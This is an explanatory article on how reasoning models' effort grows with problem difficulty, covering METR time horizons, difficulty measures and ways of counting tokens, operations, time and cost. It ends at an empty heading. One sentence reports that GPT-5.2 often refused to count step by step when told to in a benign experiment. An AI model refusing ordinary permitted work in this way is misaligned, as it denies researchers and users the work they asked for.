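# Measuring how AI reasoning effort grows with problem difficulty, and what it says about capability progress

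## What an effort curve is and what it is meant to show

An effort curve plots how much computation a reasoning model uses on a problem against the problem's difficulty. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and it writes more steps for some problems than for others. Researchers use effort curves to compare models with one another and with people. Forecasters use them to judge whether a gain in capability came from better models or from longer thinking.

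### Reasoning models and what they spend

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. It writes them one at a time, and each requires another round of computation. Before answering, a reasoning model writes many tokens in which it tries an approach, checks the result, and changes course if it finds a mistake. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about chips for running language models, reports that by the end of 2024 OpenAI had trained its o1 models to work this way through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to good results. Companies now let customers set how much a model reasons. OpenAI's setting runs from "none" to "max", and the company bills reasoning tokens as output tokens.

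This spending differs from the cost of training. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, while computation at use (inference) adds a cost to each query (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*). If training costs $100 million and the model then answers ten billion questions, training adds one cent to each. If a hard problem takes $5 of thinking, the next one like it takes another $5, however many customers the developer has. Raising performance by using more computation on the same task at inference is called inference scaling.

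### Height, slope and end point

An effort curve plots how much effort a model uses on problems against how difficult they are. Effort can be measured in tokens, time, computation or money, and difficulty by, for example, the number of cells in a puzzle or the minutes a skilled person needs to solve the problem. The curve's height is the effort used on an easy problem, its slope is how fast effort rises as problems get harder, and its end point is the difficulty at which the model stops succeeding.

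An early example shows all three. In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) gave several models the Tents puzzle, in which the player places tents beside trees on a grid, and steadily increased the grid size. On the puzzles that DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved, token use rose roughly linearly with the number of cells. The slopes were very similar, but R1 used more tokens at every size. No model solved a grid of more than 100 cells. That limit is specific to the models of early 2025, but later models' curves can be read the same way.

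The end point of an effort curve can move while its height and slope stay nearly the same. Laber and colleagues tested five models from one family, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on simple tasks such as adding up a list of numbers. Among correct answers, the height and slope of the token curve barely depended on the model's size, but the end point moved a long way. Accuracy on addition fell gradually as lists grew, and the list length that set the rate of this decline rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Both tokens and accuracy must be measured to see that the larger models handled longer lists but were no more economical with tokens.

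Success usually fades as problems get harder, so a curve's end point needs a stated success rate, often 50%, and a stated token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator had stopped every run at 10 million, the end point would have reflected the token budget rather than the models' ability.

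Beyond the end point, token counts are hard to interpret. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew harder, then wrote less past a certain threshold, although they were well short of their token limits. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports something similar in newer models. On failed attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. But in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average tokens rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 on trivial puzzles to about 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. On an unsolved problem, the count measures how long the model went on before it stopped, not how many tokens a solution would take. Many researchers therefore plot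 effort only on solved problems, and a token curve needs a success curve beside it.

### Logarithmic axes and the effort exponent

Tasks range from seconds of human work to weeks, and token counts from hundreds to hundreds of millions or more. A linear axis squeezes all but the largest values together near zero. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying by the same number always covers the same distance, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. A log-log plot uses a logarithmic scale on both axes.

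The table below gives invented token counts for three systems. Each spends 100 tokens on a one-step problem.

| Steps in the problem | Proportional: effort doubles when difficulty doubles | Cubic: effort rises eightfold when difficulty doubles | Exponential: effort doubles with each added step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 6,400 | 800 |
| 8 | 800 | 51,200 | 12,800 |
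| 16 | 1,600 | 409,600 | 3,276,800 |

On linear axes, the proportional system gives a straight line, and the cubic and exponential systems curve upward. If the vertical axis is tall enough to fit the exponential system's last value, the proportional line is invisible because it reaches only 0.05% of the axis's height. On log-log axes, all three are easy to see. The proportional system gives a straight line with a slope of 1, the cubic system gives a straight line with a slope of 3, and the exponential system still curves upward.

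A straight line on log-log axes is a power law. With E for effort and D for difficulty,

E = a·D^b, and so log E = log a + b·log D.

The number b is the effort exponent, the slope of the line. The number a sets the height, since it is the effort at difficulty 1. Any two points on the line give the exponent:

b = log(E₂/E₁) / log(D₂/D₁).

For the cubic system, doubling the difficulty multiplies effort by 8, so b is log 8 / log 2 = 3. For the proportional system, b is 1, so a task twice as long takes twice as much effort. An exponent below 1 means longer problems take less effort per unit of difficulty. Laber and colleagues found exponents between 0.52 and 0.57 when models had to pick out the number at a given position in a list, so doubling the list's length required about 43% to 48% more tokens. Switching the difficulty scale from minutes to hours changes a but not b, which is one reason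 to compare the slopes of curves before their heights.

The exponential system has no single exponent. Its log-log slope between successive rows of the table is 1, then 2, then 4, then 8, and keeps rising. But it uses less effort than the cubic system until the problem has 12 steps, so a researcher with data only on short problems could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

A fixed overhead misleads in the opposite direction. If the proportional system adds 1,000 tokens of routine preamble to every answer, its effort rises only from 1,100 tokens at one step to 2,600 at sixteen. The two-point formula then gives an exponent of about 0.3, even though each extra step still takes 100 tokens.

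### Native and required effort

A model's native effort is the amount of reasoning it does when nobody sets how long it should think. Its required effort is the smallest reasoning budget at which it reaches a chosen success rate on problems of a given difficulty. Native effort includes habits learned in training, such as checking an answer four times, so it can differ greatly from required effort.

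Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, measured both on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked it to decide whether a string holds more ones than zeros, find a pair of numbers that combine with a third in a certain way, and determine whether a path joins two points in a network. With its internal reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and the number of tokens it used rose roughly linearly with problem size. The researchers then switched the internal reasoning off and told the model to reason in its visible answer, in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. At the largest problem size, 200 words were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the number-matching and network problems, while 50 and 100 were too few. This suggests that a good deal of the model's internal reasoning on those problems had been unnecessary. The researchers could not make the same estimate for the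 counting problem, because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step in its visible answer.

A native curve describes a model at one of the effort settings that companies sell, and may not hold at another. In the Tents experiment, a higher setting gave o3-mini a steeper slope. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that the same kind of setting barely changed the token counts of two open OpenAI models on arithmetic. They concluded that it caps the length of the reasoning but does not otherwise control it.

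Measuring required effort properly means running the same problems at many budgets, which is expensive. As a shortcut, AISI recorded the fewest tokens that any observed AI agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) had needed to succeed at each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, and plotted them against the time a skilled person would take. The fitted exponent was roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which means a one-hour task takes about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

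AISI also offers a rule of thumb that tasks taking a human a minute need thousands of tokens, and tasks taking an hour need millions. Taken literally, that is a thousandfold rise in tokens over a sixtyfold increase in length, an exponent of about 1.7. This conflicts with the fitted figure, which is more trustworthy because it comes from the individual tasks. However, the fit uses the success that took the fewest tokens among many runs, which may be a lucky one, and different models supplied different points. The fit therefore describes the best of a group, and a single model that has to succeed half the time would need more tokens.

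### Why forecasters look at effort

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organization METR, proposed the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR estimates time horizons by timing people on tasks and fitting models' success rates against those times.

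That number does not include the cost of running the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls cost the missing piece of information in forecasts that extend the trend.

Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks for $1 each, and a person would charge $100 an hour. Its successor completes two-hour tasks. If each costs $2, the model still costs 1% of what the person would charge, and the developer could repeat the gain many times. If each costs $8, the share rises to 4%, and further doublings at the same rate would take it to 16%, then 64%, then about two and a half times the person's pay. The time horizon doubles on schedule in both cases, so a forecaster who sees only the horizon cannot tell them apart. Falling prices per token would delay the point at which the more expensive model costs more than a person, but they would have to fall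 quickly.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* bases its argument on the difference between total spending per task and spending as a fraction of human cost. Total spending can rise simply because the tasks are larger. A rise in the fraction should worry forecasters, because capability gains that depend on it run out once the model costs as much as the person.

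The slope also affects how far a result on short tasks extends to longer ones. Suppose two models each handle one-hour tasks for $1 and get the same score on a test made up of those tasks. On a 40-hour job for which a person would charge $4,000, the model with an exponent of 1 would cost $40 and the model with an exponent of 3 would cost $64,000.

### Explosion or proportion

The curve can be read in two ways. The first is that effort rises steeply with difficulty, as in the table's cubic and exponential columns. Each extension to harder problems then takes more additional effort than the last, and much of the recent progress has come from budgets that cannot keep growing. The hardest puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* fit this reading, since they stayed largely unsolved however many tokens the models wrote. The second is that a model's effort rises about as a person's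 does. If a job that takes a person twice as long also takes a model twice as many tokens, the growing bills almost entirely reflect larger jobs. AISI's exponents support this reading, at least for software and cybersecurity tasks that some agent finished.

Evidence that the same problems take more effort for both models and people does not distinguish between the two. Hu and Wang found that token counts correlate with human response times on all six kinds of reasoning task they tried. But if a model's token count grew with the cube of human time, the correlation would be perfect on logarithmic scales, and the model would still need an impractical number of tokens for long tasks.

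Redwood Research expects both patterns to appear in the same curve. The computation a model uses would rise in proportion to task length over some range, and beyond that range each further increase in length would take more computation than the last. A more capable model would have a longer proportional range. The plots that accompany this argument use invented data, so they illustrate the expectation but are not evidence for it. If the expectation is right, a puzzle experiment that finds explosive growth and a software study that finds proportional growth may both be correct about the part of the curve they sampled.

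## Choosing a measure of difficulty

Plotting an effort curve requires a number for how hard each problem is. Researchers use four main measures: the size of a puzzle, the number of steps in its shortest solution, the time a skilled person needs, and a difficulty estimated from test results. The same token counts can rise steeply when plotted against one measure and slowly against another.

### Puzzle size and solution length

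Size is the easiest measure of difficulty to record. A researcher who generates a puzzle knows how many cells or disks it has, and can always make a larger one. But sometimes size isn't what makes a problem hard. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large increase in length. METR suspects that a question takes about the same number of steps to answer however long the video is.

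Problems can also get harder without getting much larger. *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026) describes Harvard experiments in which models had to weigh several interacting factors at once. Accuracy dropped sharply as the number of factors grew, well before the problems approached the models' memory limits.

Counting the steps in the shortest solution comes closer to measuring the work. The Tower of Hanoi shows how much this changes the curve. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the smaller disks back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

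Suppose a model writes 10 tokens per move and a person makes one move per second:

| Disks | Moves | Model's tokens | Person's time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 7 seconds |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 9 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | 12 days |

The token count grows exponentially with the number of disks. Its log-log slope is about 5 between 5 and 10 disks and about 10 between 10 and 20. The effort exponent is exactly 1 when the same token counts are plotted against moves, because the model uses the same number of tokens per move. It is also 1 against the person's time, because the person has to make all the moves too. The exponential growth comes from the puzzle's rules, which determine how many moves are needed.

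Changing the axis has a milder effect when one measure of difficulty is a power of the other, because the switch only multiplies the exponent by a constant. For example, a square grid with n cells on each side has n² cells, so the Tents results in the previous section, which were roughly linear in the number of cells, have an exponent of about 2 against side length. When one measure grows exponentially with the other, as the number of moves does with the number of disks, a power law in the first becomes an exponential curve in the second.

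Solution length is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out the search for the solution. A player who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can make a million moves without any search. In a maze with 20 two-way forks, where a wrong turn becomes obvious only at the end, the shortest solution has 20 steps, but there are about a million routes to try. If a model tries them one by one, its effort grows exponentially with solution length and in proportion to the number of routes. A researcher could straighten almost any curve by plotting effort against the work some algorithm would do, but that would assume the model uses the same algorithm.

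### Turning human time into a time horizon

Human solving time can be used even for tasks whose steps can't be counted, and it puts a software bug and a math problem on the same scale. Using it means assuming that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's time horizon is the most developed example of this approach.

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single-step decisions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 took one minute to 30 hours and were mostly software tasks, and seven were research engineering problems with a fixed length of eight hours. METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the models and could earn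 bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR chose the geometric mean because human times are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts models' success better than the ordinary average.

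Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

In this equation, p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR puts the average β at roughly 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. At that value, a model with a two-hour time horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon would be about 24 minutes.

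Because a single curve is fitted to tasks that take anywhere from seconds to days, results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones, sometimes in odd ways. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine when all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes were changed to successes. Occasional failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%.

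The method also depends on the time a task takes people predicting whether a model will succeed at it. According to METR, human time predicts success well in competitive programming. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models did almost as well on the questions that take people longer as on the quicker ones, so METR could not measure those models' time horizons reliably.

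### Whose time, and what to do with failures

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to two hours of work by a skilled newcomer, which may be a few minutes' work for someone who knows the code.

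Using newcomers' times may change the shape of an effort curve as well as its height, because there is some evidence that newcomers are slower by a larger factor on short tasks than on long ones. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. METR timed its contractors on six of the problems. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes, which METR converts to a typical estimate of 3.9 minutes, but the contractors typically took 33 minutes. The other two were estimated to take one to four hours, and the contractors took a little over two hours, about as long as expected.

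The longer problems were therefore about 31 times as long as the shorter ones according to the estimates, but only four times as long according to the contractors' times. If a model used ten times as many tokens on the longer problems, its exponent would be 0.67 on the first scale and 1.66 on the second. Six problems are too few to establish how the slowdown varies, but the example shows that choosing whose times to use can move an exponent from below 1 to above it.

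METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are, and so closer in length to long ones. As a result, an effort curve plotted against these times is too steep.

On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR ignored the rest when it calculated task lengths. METR said many failures had little to do with difficulty, because some contractors lacked the right expertise and the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early for a task where they expected to earn more. But ignoring failures makes hard tasks look shorter, because it counts only the people who found a quick way through. METR acknowledges this bias and expects it to be worst on long tasks, where people often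 succeeded less than half the time.

One correction is to divide the time by the success rate. METR did this for OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people succeeded 72% of the time, which lengthened every task by 38%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's main data and found that counting failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes comparing models with the success rate people achieved, rather than a fixed 50%. Time horizons measured this way have risen more steeply.

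This correction affects an effort exponent more than it affects a doubling time. Suppose everyone completes a one-hour task but only 40% of people complete an eight-hour one, and a model uses eight times as many tokens on the longer task. The uncorrected exponent is 1. Dividing each task's time by its success rate turns eight hours into 20 and lowers the exponent to 0.69.

### Tasks too long to time

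Long tasks are expensive to time, so task sets contain few of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, the number estimated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but none was longer than 30 hours. In November 2026, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

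When METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR calculates that 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three. The longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its error was upward. METR's rough correction for noise would lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

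Noise in human times also flattens an effort curve. Random errors spread the points sideways, so a line fitted through them has a lower slope than the true relationship. The slope shrinks to

true variance / (true variance + error variance),

where both variances are of the logarithm of task length. METR puts the standard deviation of the error at 0.78 for a single timed attempt and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate, in natural logarithms. Suppose the true lengths in a set of tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about two-thirds of them are within a factor of 4.5 of the typical length. A true exponent of 1 would then appear as 0.79 if each task had one timed attempt, and as 0.67 if researchers had estimated every length. If the human times behind AISI's fitted exponents of 0.7 to 1.0 are about as noisy, the true exponents could be 1 or higher.

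### Difficulty estimated from test results

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, needs no human times. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from a table of who got what right. In a common version,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − δ))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. (Difficulty is usually written b, which here stands for the effort exponent.) A question's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The number s, called discrimination, measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With s = 1, a test-taker of ability 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3.

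METR's formula has the same form as item response theory's, but Kwa and colleagues set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so a model's ability becomes the logarithm of its time horizon. Item response theory estimates difficulty from the models' results, so a question that takes people a long time can still be rated as easy for models.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, used this approach on 820 problems that experts had written to require several kinds of reasoning at once. They tested 52 combinations of model and thinking level, as well as people working with AI help, and adapted the formula to allow partial credit. The average number of tokens the models used on a problem, counting both input and output, rose roughly exponentially with its estimated difficulty.

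The difficulty scale has no natural zero point or unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, or if we double them all and halve s. Patel and colleagues therefore have to set the zero point and the unit by convention. A statement such as "tokens double with each unit of difficulty" has no meaning outside their scale, even though it sounds like explosive growth.

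Much of their curve also lies beyond the models' end point. The strongest model had an ability of about 1.6, while the middle 90% of problems ranged in difficulty from −3.3 to 10.3. Every model failed the problems above 5. The average includes those failures, so the hard end of the curve does not show how much reasoning a solution would take.

### From estimated difficulty to human time

An exponential curve on this scale can be a power law in human time. Suppose effort is exponential in difficulty, E = A·e^(cδ), and difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, δ = m + k·log t. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

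E = A·e^(cm)·t^(ck),

a power law with an effort exponent of ck. The arbitrary unit has disappeared. Doubling every difficulty halves c and doubles k, so their product stays the same.

The exponent can still be below or above 1. Suppose tokens double with each unit of difficulty. If a task that takes people ten times as long is three units harder, it needs eight times as many tokens, and the exponent is 0.90. If it is five units harder, it needs 32 times as many, and the exponent is 1.5. Patel and colleagues did not time people working alone on their problems, so nobody can calculate the exponent from their data.

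Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If token use on these tasks is also exponential in difficulty, it should barely rise between 2 and 30 minutes and then climb as a power law in human time. A researcher who fits a single line from one minute to ten hours would get an exponent too low for the long tasks, which matter most to forecasters.

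### Whether capability has a natural scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. For example, going from 20% to 30% on a test may not be the same improvement as going from 30% to 40%. Item response theory gets equal units only by assuming that every question follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the results about as well and would space the models differently. Without some such assumption, the data can only rank the models.

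Lewis extends the argument to human time. Psychologists find that the time people take on a problem grows roughly exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and their ability. If so, steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons, and the exponential would reflect how people work rather than how AI is progressing. Treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability also gives strange results. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6, which would make a single update a larger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

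The objection is a good reason not to call a model "twice as capable" because its time horizon has doubled, but it is much weaker against plotting effort against human time. Hours have a true zero and equal units, and employers pay for them. Researchers can check whether a job with twice the human labor takes twice the tokens without deciding whether it is twice as difficult. Lewis accepts part of this reply: a model that can do tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as productive, and economic measures are the least bad available.

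Price can be a poor guide to difficulty, although it may seem a more direct economic measure than time. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1 on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices.

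## Choosing a measure of effort

Effort, the vertical axis of an effort curve, can be measured in tokens, arithmetic operations, elapsed time or money. The choice of unit can change the effort exponent, even for the same model on the same tasks.

### Tokens

Most studies count tokens, because companies report them with each answer and the count does not depend on prices or hardware. Token counts work well for comparing one model's effort on short and long problems, but less well for comparing different models, because each token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one.

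*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition math problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both solved. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, about 25 times as many. But Gemini's tokens were much cheaper, so its answer cost only 2.5 times as much.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to treating the number of reasoning tokens as a measure of "thinking effort". An effort curve can still be valid despite this objection, because it only requires that every token uses computation, and even tokens that contribute nothing to the answer do.

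### Arithmetic operations

Counting operations puts models of different sizes on one scale. A common estimate is two operations per token for each parameter the model uses, one multiplication and one addition. We must also add the operations for attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. This number grows as the context (all the text available to the model) gets longer.

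*Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calculates the context length beyond which attention takes more operations than the rest of the model combined. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, that length is 124,000 tokens. Only a quarter of the model's layers use full attention. If they all did, the length would be 30,000 tokens.

This can raise the effort exponent. If Qwen3.6-27B writes T tokens in one unbroken context, the number of operations is proportional to

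T + T² / (2 × 124,000).

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the operations by 13.5, and going from 100,000 to a million multiplies them by 36. If tokens rise in proportion to task length, operations grow as task length to the power of 1.13 over the first range and 1.55 over the second.

Operations also depend on caching, in which a server saves its work on earlier tokens and reuses it. Wisznia and colleagues used recorded agent runs to calculate the effect of deleting the model's earlier reasoning before each new call. With full caching, deletion made the runs 1.74 times as expensive, because the server had to reprocess the text that followed the deleted passages. Without caching, deletion cut the cost to 0.34 times the original.

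The number of operations is the best measure for comparing open models of different sizes. Outsiders cannot count operations for most leading commercial models, because the companies do not publish the models' sizes or designs.

### Elapsed time

Elapsed time matters to someone with a deadline, and it is the easiest measure to compare with human work. But it also depends on the chips, how busy the server is, and how much of the work runs in parallel.

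Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, made an open model skip its reasoning and write many short solutions at once. On theorem-proving problems, where software can check each proof, this matched the accuracy of ordinary reasoning with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. They measured delay by the length of the longest answer. In other cases parallel runs save time but use more tokens, so anyone reporting time should also report the hardware and the number of simultaneous runs.

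Time and money can also rank models differently. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, a US high-school math competition. The median waiting time on the first 20 problems was about 17 seconds for Sonnet and 18 for Fable. Fable's median cost was about two and a half times Sonnet's.

### Money

Cost in dollars combines reading, writing and tool use in one number, and it is the right measure for judging whether anyone would pay for the work. But prices change for commercial reasons. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $14 for GPT-5.2 in early 2026. Prices also differ between sellers. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (*The Reasoning Tax*, 2026) ran open models on their own server and found that the same work cost 2 to 26 times less than through a cloud service, assuming they kept the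 server busy.

The listed price per token is an unreliable guide to what a model costs to run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared eight models in pairs on nine sets of tasks, and in 21.8% of comparisons the model with the lower listed price cost more. Moon reports that the figure is about one in three in an updated version of their study. Researchers who report costs should therefore publish the token counts and the date of the price list, so that others can recalculate the costs.

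A bill also leaves out the user's time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) values waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. In one comparison, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every effort setting. This assumes the user does nothing else while the model works.

### Hidden reasoning

Many companies show only a summary of their models' reasoning but charge for all of it. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a study of models from 2025, estimated the hidden part from the number of tokens billed. For open models, the visible text had 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token. For OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's, it had about 0.3, so most of the billed text was hidden.

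Some companies also report a separate count of reasoning tokens, but Nous Research found it unreliable. Anthropic's figure gave the length of the summary, and some other models' figures were larger than the total for the whole response. When the reported count failed such checks and the reasoning was hidden, the researchers used

reasoning tokens = billed output tokens − (characters in the answer / 3.1).

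For example, if a company bills 5,000 output tokens for a 3,100-character answer, about 1,000 of them are the answer and about 4,000 are hidden reasoning.

Moon found that the costs calculated from reported token counts matched the changes in the account balance to the cent. This shows that the company charged for the tokens it reported, but not that the model produced them or needed to. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines one way a company could exploit this. If it answers by generating several lines of reasoning and comparing their conclusions, it could generate more than necessary and bill for the extras.

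### Attempts, samples, tools and failures

A sensible rule is to count everything the method used to get its answer, including work that it threw away.

- **Parallel samples:** Add up the tokens in all of them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, had an open OpenAI model answer each problem from the 2025 AIME 48 times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 80% to at least 90%, but tokens per problem rose from about 6,400 to 307,600.
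- **Retries:** Count the failed attempts as well as the one that worked. Sun and colleagues did this when they tested starting at the lowest effort setting and moving to the highest only after a failure. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and usually cost less. It requires a reliable way to check answers.
- **Tool calls:** Count the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, because an agent typically rereads its history at every call. On tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that switching reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much as the "low" setting. The model averaged 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4. A count of reasoning tokens would have made the more expensive setting look free.
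- **Failed runs:** Keep them in the accounts. Moon sorted every call into correct, wrong, out of tokens, no answer for another reason, or technical failure, and then divided total spending by the number of correct answers.

Including the tokens spent on failed attempts can make the curve much steeper. Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens per attempt on one-hour tasks and succeeds 80% of the time, but uses 80,000 per attempt on eight-hour tasks and succeeds 20% of the time. Tokens per attempt then grow with task length with an exponent of 1. But tokens per success rise from 12,500 to 400,000, which is an exponent of 1.67. Researchers should say whether their curve shows tokens per attempt or tokens per success.

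### One task in four measures

Suppose an agent fixes a software bug in 20 model calls. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each call it writes 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back from a tool, and everything stays in its history. The model reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 50 per second, and each tool call takes 10 seconds. The model provider charges $10 per million tokens written, $2 per million read and $0.20 per million read from the cache. The model has the same design as Qwen3.6-27B, so each token takes about 54 billion operations, not counting attention.

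| Measure | One run | One run without caching | Four runs in parallel | One run of 40 calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Tokens read and written | 600,000 | 600,000 | 2,400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Elapsed time | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Operations (quadrillions) | 3.2 | 37 | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| Money | $0.37 | $1.36 | $1.47 | $0.88 |

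Without caching, the agent writes the same number of tokens, but the computer performs nearly 12 times as many operations. Running four attempts at once quadruples every measure of effort except elapsed time.

The last column gives the exponent for each measure if a bug that takes a person twice as long also takes the agent twice as many calls. The exponent is 1 for tokens written and for time, 1.04 for operations and 1.26 for money. It is 1.74 for all tokens read and written, because the agent rereads a longer history at each call. Two researchers who both report "tokens" for the same runs could therefore disagree about whether effort rises in proportion to task length.

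### Measuring native effort

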